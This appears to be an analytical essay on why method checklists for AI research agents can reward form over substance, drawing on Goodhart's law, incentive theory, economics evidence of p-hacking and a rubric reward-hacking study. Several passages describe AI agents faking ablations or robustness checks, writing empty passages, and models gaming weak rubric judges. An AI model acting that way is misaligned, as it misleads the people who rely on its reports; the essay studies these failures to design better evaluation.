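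This error can be as large as the gains that researchers claim for new methods. Many papers claim that a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a language model's parameters during training, is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters.

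Their study concerns baselines, but an ablated system is also a baseline, and its settings were chosen for a different system. Wen and colleagues show how badly such settings can transfer. The best weight decay is about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, although the two are conceptually similar. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends comparable tuning budgets for all methods and warns that settings borrowed from AdamW may put a new method at a disadvantage. Comparable tuning would also make ablations fairer, but an agent ablating four components would have to tune five systems instead of one. As a compromise, it could retune only the settings most likely to interact with the missing component, often the learning rate, and report which ones stayed fixed.

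A related problem arises when researchers switch off part of a trained model to study how it works. The rest of the model then receives signals that never occurred in training, which causes some of the damage. The measured damage also depends on what replaces the missing signal, such as zero, an average or a value from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that leaves the model performing best, and proves that no other replacement of this general kind gives a smaller loss. Any remaining loss is better evidence that the model needed the information.

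Often the most informative ablation replaces a component instead of removing it. In the image classifier example, the useful ablation kept the extra practice but chose the pictures at random. *AblationBench* (2025), which tested how well language models plan ablations, found that they were much better at identifying removals than modifications. When they proposed a modification, they often just varied a setting. *AbGen* (2025), a similar test, describes a plan that experts faulted because every variant kept the method's core component, so the plan could not show that component's effect. An agent can fill an ablation table with such variants without testing its main claim.

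### Failing to find a difference

Tests of claims that something makes no difference are especially easy to pass. Suppose the agent with the classifier claims that its trick does not harm accuracy on rare animals. It compares accuracy with and without the trick, finds no statistically significant difference and reports a pass.

A test at the usual 5% threshold passes 95% of the time if there is no difference. If there is one, the pass rate depends on the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose the agent has so few pictures of rare animals that the standard error of the comparison (the typical size of its chance error) is 1.5 percentage points. If the trick lowers accuracy by one point, the test will detect the drop only about 10% of the time and will pass the other 90%. A pass is therefore only 1.06 times as likely if the trick makes no difference as if it lowers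 accuracy by one point (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90).

Adding more such checks helps very little. Passing ten independent checks, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, gives a combined ratio of about 1.7. A reader who started from even odds would end at 63%, compared with 90% after a single check with a ratio of 9. Matching that single check would take 41 of the weak ones, each using fresh data. Yet ten rows of "no significant difference" fill more of a report than one good test, and they satisfy a requirement to examine subgroups.

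The severity requirement also applies here, and it takes the size of the observed difference into account. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives the calculation. For the claim that accuracy fell by less than one point, severity is the probability of observing a larger drop than the agent did if the true drop were exactly one point. If the agent observed a drop of 0.2 points, the severity is about 70%, which is modest support for the claim. If it observed a drop of 2.5 points, the result is still not significant, so the check still passes, but the severity is only 16% and the data suggest that accuracy fell.

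The remedy is to require the agent to show that the trick does no meaningful harm. The agent first states the smallest drop that would matter, here one point. The trick then passes only if the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, rules out a drop that large. With the small sample, even a harmless trick would fail about 90% of the time, because the sample is too small to reliably rule out a one-point drop. With 24 times as many pictures, a harmless trick would pass about 90% of the time and one that causes a full one-point drop would pass only 2.5% of the time, a ratio of about 36.

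### Checks that ought to pass

One objection is that careful researchers run many sanity checks that they fully expect to pass, and these look worthless if a good check is one that might fail. For example, researchers confirm that probabilities add up to one, that units match and that a result has a plausible size. They may also train a classifier on randomly shuffled labels to confirm that it does no better than chance, because a higher score would suggest that the answers are leaking into its input.

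However, a check that nearly always passes may still fail when there is an error. Mayo (2008) distinguishes the ease of passing from the ease of passing erroneously. In one of her examples, a woman measures her desk with a good tape measure. Her conclusion about its length is bound to match the measurement because she based it on the measurement, but the tape measure would rarely lead her to a wrong length. Similarly, the shuffled-label check usually passes because most classifiers have no leak, and it would usually fail if there were one.

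Suppose one training set-up in ten has a leak, and the check passes 99% of the time without a leak and 5% of the time with one. A pass then lowers the chance of a leak from 10% to about 0.6%, so the check is well worth running. But a pass is almost no evidence on whether practice on hard pictures improves accuracy or the gain was a fluke, because the check would pass equally often in both cases. A sanity check supports the main claim only to the extent that the particular error it tests for was a serious threat to that claim.

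One of Fei and colleagues' agents cited a normal zinc concentration of 10 to 100 picomolar in cells, then simulated healthy cells at 0.46 picomolar and reported that zinc rose up to 1,300-fold in cancer. Comparing the simulated baseline with the cited range would have shown in seconds that the baseline was far too low.

A sensible grader would therefore penalise a report for missing sanity checks without counting passed ones as evidence for its conclusion. The grader would also want evidence that each check can detect the error it is meant to catch, such as a run in which that error was planted deliberately. Otherwise an agent could list twenty passed sanity checks under "robustness", even though each might have a ratio close to 1 for the claim in question.

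## Why does a known checklist draw effort towards form?

A known checklist draws effort towards form when describing a check earns as much credit as running it and takes less work. The strength of this pull depends on what the agent saves, what it risks, and what running the check might reveal.

### When form pays

Suppose a real robustness check costs an agent 10 units of effort, while a passage that merely looks like one costs 1. A judge exposes the imitation with probability p, and exposure costs the agent 30, which covers everything it loses, including the claim. The imitation then costs 1 + 30p on average, so form pays while

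1 + 30p < 10, or p < 0.3.

Suppose a real check takes 10 units of effort, an imitation takes 1, and the penalty for a detected imitation is equivalent to 30. If the judge exposes one imitation in ten, the agent loses an average of 4 units by imitating the check, compared with 10 by doing it. The real check becomes the better choice only when the detection rate exceeds 0.3, which is the effort saved by imitating divided by the penalty. Tripling the penalty would lower this threshold to 0.1.

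Penalties work only if the judge can tell real checks from imitations. Suppose the judge also condemns real checks, with probability f. The expected burden of real compliance is then 10 + 30f, and the burden of imitation is lower whenever p − f is below 0.3. For example, a judge who exposes half of the imitations but wrongly condemns a quarter of the real checks does not deter imitation, because its expected burden is 16, compared with 17.5 for real compliance. If p and f are equal, no penalty helps, however large.

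Reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a high score, can have the same result without the agent making this calculation. An agent in training will probably come up with an acceptable passage more often than a well-designed check, because the passage is easier to produce, and each success makes such passages more likely.

Making computation free would remove the incentive to satisfy a checklist in form only if the checks were chores, such as formatting references. But a real check can fail and rule out the claim. Suppose an accepted claim is worth 20 to the agent and a real check would fail with probability 0.4. Running the check then lowers the agent's expected payoff by 8, in addition to the effort it takes, and form is the better choice for the agent while p is below 0.57. Making all effort free lowers that threshold only to 0.27.

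Agents have the strongest incentive to fake checks on the claims most likely to be false. In the earlier model of robustness checks, a true claim passes with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. If effort still carries no penalty and the judge exposes 20% of imitations, an imitation has an expected loss of 6, while a real check has an expected loss of 2 for a true claim and 14 for a false one. An agent that knew which of its claims were true would therefore test those and fake the rest. The judge would then see an unexposed pass for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would drop from 3 to about 1.1. Real agents know less than that, but even a rough sense of which claims are shaky would push them in the same direction.

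### Work that nobody scores

An agent also has to divide its effort among many tasks, and a judge can score only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure.

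In the model, a worker puts effort into each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. If two tasks compete for the same attention and only one earns a bonus, the worker shifts towards that one. For a worker who does not mind risk, their formula for the best bonus on the measured task reduces to

bonus = B₁ − s · B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and s is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and s is 0.5, the bonus comes out at −0.5. The employer should then discourage the measured task, useful as it is. If work on one task makes the other easier, s is negative, and the bonus should exceed the measured task's own value.

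A judge can easily see whether a research report contains an ablation, but it is much harder to see whether the agent asked which rival explanation could account for the result. Producing ablations and thinking about rival explanations compete when the agent has a limited number of steps, because a third ablation table takes steps away from designing one good ablation. They can also support each other, since code that makes it easy to switch components on and off helps with both. The case for giving credit for ablations depends on which effect is larger, and I expect that to vary between agents.

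A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result assumes that the contractor will do some good work without a bonus. By analogy, a lab that stopped scoring ablations would benefit only if its agents still ran informative ones unprompted.

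Their model also covers workers who manipulate the measure, for instance by adjusting accounting figures. An empty ablation is more like this manipulation than like neglect, because the agent spends effort on the task that the judge scores. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the incentive until the waste balances the extra work the incentive produces.

### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply

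*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. All four can affect process criteria, but they need different remedies.

The regressional variant arises because every score contains some error. Someone who picks the highest-scoring report from a large batch selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a report that scores 10 points above the mean will on average be only 5 points above the mean in quality. This happens even when the agents are honest and have never seen the checklist.

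In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation pushes scores outside the range where anyone observed the link between scores and quality. When each robustness check took a person days, papers with three checks may well have been better than papers with none, but that experience is a poor guide to the quality of reports with 200 checks.

In the causal variant, someone acts on a proxy as though it produced the goal. Ablations may correlate with sound conclusions only because careful researchers tend to produce both. If so, a lab that requires every agent to run an ablation will get more ablations, but its conclusions will be no sounder. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention metric manipulation, and here the lab does it unintentionally.

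The adversarial variant requires a second party with different goals. One subtype is named after a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. Breeding had not affected the number of dead cobras until the bounty gave people a reason to raise it. The equivalent for robustness checks is running hundreds of hidden attempts.

The cobra effect is the closest match to compliance in form only, at least when the agent benefits from a good score. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about. The distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. For example, a more accurate judge reduces the regressional error but doesn't help a lab that requires ablations because it mistakenly believes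 they produce careful work.

Over-optimising a checklist may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. If the distribution of gaps has a long tail, raising the measure can lead to worse results on the goal. A report that complies only in form can have about the largest gap possible, because it can get a full score with no testing behind it. This suggests that over-optimising a checklist could do harm, but nobody can apply the theorem without knowing how common such reports are.

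### When a score can still draw real effort

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when scoring visible features can still succeed. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only the features they improve, and computes a score from those features. The agent chooses the mix of actions that scores highest.

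Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and it also applies to a research agent. Suppose an hour of real testing adds 2 points to the agent's robustness section and 2 points to its ablation section, while an hour of imitation, spent only on making one section look good, adds 3 points to that section. Imitation adds more points to a single section, but matching one hour of real testing in both sections would take 40 minutes of imitation for each, or 80 minutes in total. If the two sections have equal weight, real testing earns 4 points an hour and imitation earns 3.

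How the checklist weights its sections can draw the agent's effort towards form. If the robustness section counts three times as much as the ablation section, an hour of real testing earns 8 weighted points and an hour spent making the robustness section look good earns 9, so the agent stops testing. In this example, real testing earns more only if neither section counts more than twice as much as the other.

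If imitation adds 5 points an hour, no weights can make the agent prefer real testing. It can match an hour of real testing with 24 minutes of imitation per section, 48 minutes in total, and use the remaining 12 to raise the score further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such cases no scoring rule that rewards better features can get the agent to do the real work. They also prove that whenever some rule of this kind can, a weighted sum can too.

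If real work takes 10 units of effort and an imitation takes 1, as in the earlier example, and we leave exposure aside, one piece of real work would have to meet ten requirements to take no more effort than ten imitations. That is a discouragingly high number, although real work does sometimes meet several requirements at once, since the same flexible code can produce the robustness table and the ablation.

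The model also assumes that real effort can only improve the features, which leaves out the possibility that a test fails. If a checklist gives credit for "the finding is robust" instead of for testing robustness, an honest agent with a false claim will often lose points by running the test, and the calculation above is then too optimistic.

Keeping the checklist secret does not reliably solve the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can learn much about a rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. A later paper, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), extends the analysis to agents who may not fully understand the rule. Its agents invest enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always try to raise their score. A checklist is closer to the later model, because an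 agent gains nothing from work beyond what is needed to tick each box.

All these results assume that the evaluator knows which actions are real work. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that this requires causal knowledge. They consider a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software, which leads applicants to contribute more. This improves applicants' skills if contributing makes people better programmers, but if contributions are only a sign of existing skill, applicants just learn to display that sign. Data on applicants' skills and contributions would look much the same in both cases.

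They define the improvement that a scoring rule brings about as

improvement = average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality before.

A rule encourages improvement if it raises quality, and otherwise it encourages gaming. This definition is blunt, since it counts even a rule that everybody ignores as encouraging gaming. But it makes clear that one would have to measure the rule's effect on quality. For a method checklist, quality could be the share of reported claims that are true. One could give the checklist to a random half of a group of agents and have someone independently replicate the claims of both halves. If 60% of the claims held up in each half, the checklist would not have improved quality, even if the agents had filled in every table.

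A robustness check improves a study mainly by leading the agent to withdraw or weaken a claim when the check fails. If the agent looks for another check instead, the report gets longer but still makes the same false claim.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing good incentives requires this causal knowledge. Suppose two quantities are linked, but nobody knows which one influences the other, and people can change only the first. Some scoring rule can improve the second if the first influences it, but none can if the influence runs the other way. A general method for designing good incentives would therefore reveal the direction of every such link, which one usually can't determine from observational data. The proof assumes that wherever one quantity influences another, some change to the first would improve the second. Good incentives may still be possible, but designers need experiments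 or other causal evidence to find them.

Scoring only a symptom of good work can still improve the work if doing good work is the easiest way to produce the symptom. In one of their examples, the rule scores only a feature that quality affects but that does not affect quality. Quality still rises, provided that changing the feature along with its underlying cause takes less effort than changing the feature alone.

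### How an agent comes to know the checklist

An agent can learn what a judge looks for in at least four ways. Some involve optimisation, meaning a search for whatever raises a score, and others involve only imitation.

A checklist draws effort towards form most directly when the agent receives it as instructions. An agent told to "include an ablation" can write something that fits the words even if nobody scores the result, perhaps because it reads the instruction too literally or does not know what an ablation is for. Nothing is being optimised during the run, although earlier training may have taught the agent that fitting the words of an instruction usually earns approval.

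Language models learn publication norms from their training text. Machine learning papers often put an ablation table after the main results, so a model that learns to predict such papers learns to write the table. The researchers who wrote those papers wanted to satisfy reviewers, and they rarely described the analyses they had dropped. A model could therefore learn selective reporting by imitation, without being rewarded for it.

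Revising in response to feedback within a run is a form of optimisation, even though it leaves the model unchanged. Suppose an automated reviewer scores each draft and the agent revises until the score stops rising. The agent can infer a hidden checklist from the comments and first try changes that take little work. If adding a paragraph headed "Robustness" raises the score as much as a new experiment would, the agent can discover this without being told to cut corners.

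A training reward optimises the model itself over many runs. The checklist can shape the model's habits even if the model never sees it, as long as it influences which outputs earn a high reward. The model keeps those habits in later runs that nobody scores.

When someone tightens the standard, an agent that only imitates will keep producing the usual tables whatever the judge checks, but an agent that is still being optimised against the new judge will find the judge's remaining weaknesses.

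### Training a model on rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the training route directly. Their rubrics score answers to medical and scientific questions, not research methods. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model was given only the question, not the rubric, and wrote sixteen answers to each one. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

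The design separates two failures that would otherwise look alike. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it does not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse. To detect the first, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. To detect the second, they asked the panel to compare answers without the rubrics.

For the first failure, they looked at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated how often all three panel models rejected the credit.

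| Training judge and field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level. A judge that makes random mistakes will give some wrong new credits even if the answers barely change, so much of the 39% at the first checkpoint is probably noise. The increase of 26 percentage points is harder to explain that way. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in medicine, so the problem does not seem limited to the smallest model.

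The model also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The training score kept rising, so it did not show the decline. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still 0.316 at step 450.

The judges' errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size across 53,447 cases. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In about 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

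Such errors would seriously weaken a method checklist. Suppose a requirement is to "remove the selection of hard pictures and keep the additional training". A judge who is satisfied when only half of this is done will accept the empty ablation from the image classifier example, and one who matches by topic will accept any table headed "ablation".

The second failure appeared even with the strong judge. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the trained model with answers from the original one on 500 questions. Leaving out ties, 432 comparisons remained. With the rubric, a majority of the panel preferred the trained model in 373 of them (86%). Without it, a majority preferred the original model in 355 (82%). (The running text of the paper gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which do not quite match these counts.)

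On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness. They lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance, 0.9 for factual correctness and about 1 for overall quality. Their average length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. As answers to the same question met more of the "contains something" criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. These are correlations,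 and the experiment did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

The comparison without rubrics also favoured the original model's shorter answers, because the judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice. On the HealthBench questions, overall quality declined by only about a quarter of a point. All the judges were language models, and each configuration had a single training run. For these reasons, the direction of the result seems more certain than its size.

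In a side experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues compared two of the ways a model can come to know a checklist. When they included the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, the panel's average score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training under the weak judge, without showing the model the rubric, never raised the score above 0.38. In science, the instructions raised the score from 0.30 to 0.65, while training raised it to at most 0.36. Telling a model the criteria can thus raise its score far more than hundreds of training steps. The panel judged that the answers really met those criteria, but the experiment did not test whether they were better overall.

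It is mainly the mechanism that carries over to research agents. Like most of the criteria in the study, "include an ablation" and "test robustness" require something to be present, and a judge can miss half of a method requirement as easily as half of a medical one. The percentages do not carry over, because the model in the study wrote single answers and ran no experiments, and a judge of research may have code and logs to check.

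The gap between form and substance could well be wider in research. An answer can meet a medical criterion that requires it to mention a drug's side effects just by including the right sentence. But when a method checklist requires an agent to test robustness, the sentence only reports that the agent did so, and the agent can write it whether or not the test was any good.

There is less evidence about rubrics that score research itself. Mahmoud and colleagues cite one relevant project, *Training AI co-scientists using rubric rewards* by Goel and colleagues (2025), which concerns research plans. They cite it for the concern that gains from training on self-graded rubrics may not carry over to stronger evaluators. They also report that He and colleagues (2025) saw models produce wordy self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges, which is a direct warning about requiring self-review. Plans are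 an especially weak basis for rewarding method, because a plan can earn full credit for promising an ablation that the agent may later replace with an empty one.

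## What have human researchers done with checks they knew about?

Human researchers have worked for decades under method requirements they knew about. Their publications show that some gamed the requirements, many ignored them, and in a few cases the papers got better.

### A pile-up just above ten

Economists often have to estimate causal effects without running an experiment, such as how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. People who stay in school longer differ in many other ways from those who leave, so simply comparing their earnings is misleading. Economists may therefore use an instrumental variable, something that changes schooling but affects earnings only through schooling. Living near a college might qualify. If it raises schooling by 0.2 years on average and earnings by 2%, the estimated effect of a full year is 2% divided by 0.2, or 10%.

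The method works badly when the instrument barely changes schooling, because the economist then divides by a small number that she doesn't know precisely. The first-stage F-statistic is a check for this problem. With a single instrument, it is the instrument's estimated effect on schooling divided by its standard error, with the result squared. If F is 4 in the example, the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from 0.004 to 0.396 years, and dividing 2% by those limits gives a range of 5% to 500% per year of schooling. If F is 10, the range is about 6% to 26%. A common rule of thumb is that F should exceed 10.

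In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) looked for signs that researchers respond to such thresholds. They collected 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018. The articles with instrumental variables contained 2,175 first-stage F-statistics. About 12% of these were below 10, and the most common values were just above 10. A third of the articles reported no F-statistic at all.

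If researchers reported every first stage, F values slightly below 10 should be about as common as values slightly above, since nothing about schools or colleges makes instruments cluster just over 10. The shortage below 10 suggests that some results went unpublished or were changed before publication. Changing them isn't hard, because an instrument whose F would average about 7 still exceeds 10 roughly one time in four by luck. A researcher who tries several sets of control variables therefore has a fair chance of finding one that passes.

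Values below 10 may also be scarce because researchers dropped projects when they found their instruments were weak, which is what the rule is for. The F-statistics alone can't show whether researchers did this or searched for numbers that passed. But Brodeur and colleagues also found that the main results of studies with relatively weak instruments cluster more tightly around the thresholds for statistical significance, which fits searching for passing numbers better than honestly dropping projects.

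Such searching is known as p-hacking, and some methods show more of it than others. In a narrow band around the 5% significance threshold, instrumental-variable articles had 18% more significant results than insignificant ones, while randomised trials had slightly fewer. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the insignificant results expected from instrumental-variable studies are missing, compared with 1.5% for randomised trials. Differences in the authors' experience or institutions did not explain the gap. One likely reason is that randomisation settles many choices that an instrumental-variable study leaves open.

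Peer review made no visible difference. Brodeur and colleagues found pre-submission working papers for 279 of the articles, and the test statistics in them followed almost the same pattern as the published ones. They don't infer dishonesty from any of this. The gaming was also limited. Economics had about 1.1 results just above the 5% threshold for every one just below it, while earlier samples from political science and sociology had more than two.

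### Checks meant to find nothing

A placebo test applies the main analysis where no effect should exist. The economist might test whether living near a college appears to raise the earnings of people who left school before the college opened. If it does, something else about those places probably affects earnings, and her main estimate is suspect. Here a researcher wants an insignificant result, so she is tempted to leave out the significant ones.

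Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, tested whether researchers report placebo tests selectively. They searched 11 journals from 2009 to 2021 and found 377 papers with placebo tests that were expected to show no effect, with a median of eight such tests per paper.

Their method works because even a sound research design sometimes fails a placebo test by chance. At the 5% threshold, 5% of placebo tests should come out significant if every design is sound, and half of those, or 2.5% of all placebo tests, should point in the same direction as the main result. Flawed designs would push the share of significant tests higher, so a share below 5% means that significant tests are missing from the published record.

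In the average paper, 3.10% of placebo tests were significant, and only 1.29% were significant in the same direction as the main result. Chance is very unlikely to explain either shortfall. If authors reported all their insignificant placebo tests, these averages imply that roughly four in ten of the significant ones are missing, as are about half of those that point the same way as the main result. The true shares are probably higher, because some designs must have had real flaws. As with weak instruments, part of the gap may come from authors who abandoned a study after a failed test, or from journals that rejected the paper.

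A paper that reports only passed placebo tests should reassure readers less than it seems to. If the tests are independent, a sound study with eight of them will have at least one significant result about a third of the time. Yet in at least 98.9% of the papers, researchers concluded that their placebo tests supported the design. Readers who treat any failed test as disqualifying give honest researchers a reason to hide one.

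Pre-trend tests are another check that researchers pass by finding nothing. Economists use them with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome changed in a group affected by a policy with how it changed in an unaffected group. The method assumes that, without the policy, the outcome would have moved in parallel in the two groups. A pre-trend test checks whether it did so before the policy began.

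Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, warns that tests for differences in trends before a policy change may have too little power to detect a real difference. Suppose employment in one state was already falling by half a percentage point a year relative to its neighbour when the state raised its minimum wage. If the test compares the two years before the change, with a standard error of half a point, it will miss the trend 83% of the time. An economist who relies on the test will then blame the minimum wage for a decline that was already under way.

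Roth also warns that keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. In the example, the state passes more easily if employment happened to be unusually high in the last year before the policy, because the earlier decline then looks smaller. But the economist measures the policy's effect from that same year, so the drop afterwards looks larger. If the chance errors in each year are independent and equally large, the average bias one year after the policy is 0.5 points across all studies and about 0.57 among those that pass. Roth's simulations, calibrated to a survey of recent papers in leading economics journals, suggest that both problems matter in practice.

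Showing readers more of the data did not obviously help either. About three quarters of the difference-in-differences articles in Brodeur and colleagues' sample included a graph of the groups' outcomes over time, which arguably makes it harder to claim an effect that isn't there. These articles reported significant results about as often as those without one. In political science, *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis* (2023) reanalysed 37 articles that followed groups over time, all from three leading journals, and found that only a small minority were highly robust.

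### A checklist that nobody checked

The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal research should report, including how the researchers housed the animals, whether they assigned them to groups at random, and whether the people measuring the outcomes were blinded, meaning they did not know which animals had received the treatment. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether papers follow the guidelines more closely when a journal requests a completed checklist.

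The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts that PLOS ONE received between March and June 2015. For a random half, the editorial office told authors they must complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had addressed each item. The other half went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and two trained assessors scored each accepted manuscript on 38 items without knowing its group.

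No paper in either group met every item. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one item clearly improved, the description of husbandry conditions such as light, temperature and food, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1% of papers. Researchers can add those details after the experiment is over. Blinding has to be done during the experiment, and about 19% of papers in both groups reported it. More papers reported random assignment with the request (41.5%) than without it (29.1%), but Hair and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. The trial could reliably detect only large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it may have missed modest gains on other items.

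Enforcement was the weak point, because nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and papers still proceeded when their authors ignored two requests for a checklist. About 300 of the accepted papers came with a completed checklist, but none met all 38 items. The trial doesn't show how many of their authors made false claims on the checklist, because the assessors scored only the papers.

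Other evidence suggests that papers do not always match what their authors claim about them. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018. In 18 of them, the authors said they had complied with the ARRIVE guidelines, but none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a checklist, and the entries did not always match the paper. For example, information on the animals' health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

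A checklist did better at the Nature journals, whose editors were much more involved. From May 2013, researchers revising a life science manuscript for these journals had to complete one. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) counted the animal studies that reported on all four of randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations and excluded animals. The count rose from 0 of 203 before the change to 31 of 181 after it. In matched papers from other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

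This comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the Nature journals could have contributed. It also measured disclosure rather than conduct, because authors could satisfy the blinding item by stating that they had not blinded anyone. Disclosure is still useful, since readers can discount an unblinded result only if the paper reports the lack of blinding. But five in six papers under the compulsory checklist still left out at least one of the four items.

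Calls for more rigour seem to achieve little on their own. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* scored papers automatically and found that *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points over the few years around its push for rigour. The average for the journal PNAS, which had published several reports calling for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

### Plans written in advance

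Preregistration limits selection only if the plan settles the choices that could change the answer. The placebo-test study that Dreber and colleagues preregistered is a good example. They could have counted all significant placebo tests, only those in the same direction as the main result, or only those in the opposite direction. The first two counts fell clearly short of what chance predicts, but the third did not (p = 0.087). A vague plan "to test for selective reporting" would have let them choose among these counts after seeing the data. Their plan named the same-direction count as the primary test and the other two as secondary, and they reported all three. A research assistant also withheld the list of papers from them until they had posted the plan.

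Departures from a plan are common even in careful work, and readers need to be able to see them and judge their timing. Hair and colleagues list theirs. For instance, they dropped six of the 108 questions their assessors had answered, because the guidelines did not strictly require those items. They did this after collecting the data but before learning which papers belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the questions to favour the checklist. If they had not reported the change, a reader could have discovered it only by comparing the paper with the protocol.

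It is harder to say how much preregistration has reduced selective reporting in economics as a whole. In Brodeur and colleagues' data on economic methods, randomised trials showed the least p-hacking, and readers most expect a preregistered plan for trials. But trials also leave researchers fewer choices, so plans can't explain the whole difference. In the three top journals with data for both periods, the overall pattern did not improve between 2005–2011 and 2015–2018, but most of the articles in the later sample were not trials, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a detailed plan either.

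### Better answers about the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to answer a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars or gives enough detail for others to reproduce the experiments. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors a language model that compared these answers with the paper and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Only the authors saw its feedback, which played no part in acceptance decisions.

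The assistant marked at least 8 of the 15 checklist questions as needing improvement in each of the 234 submissions it received. Only 63 authors answered a survey afterwards, and about 70% of them found the assistant useful. In the 35 responses that described specific changes, authors most often planned to improve their justifications in the checklist (14 responses), compared with 6 responses that mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing.

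In 40 cases, authors resubmitted the same paper to the assistant, and in 39 of them they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some of these authors may well have improved their papers too, since a longer justification can point to a new paragraph in the paper. Goldberg and colleagues analysed the changes to the checklists, so the lengths alone don't show which authors did so.

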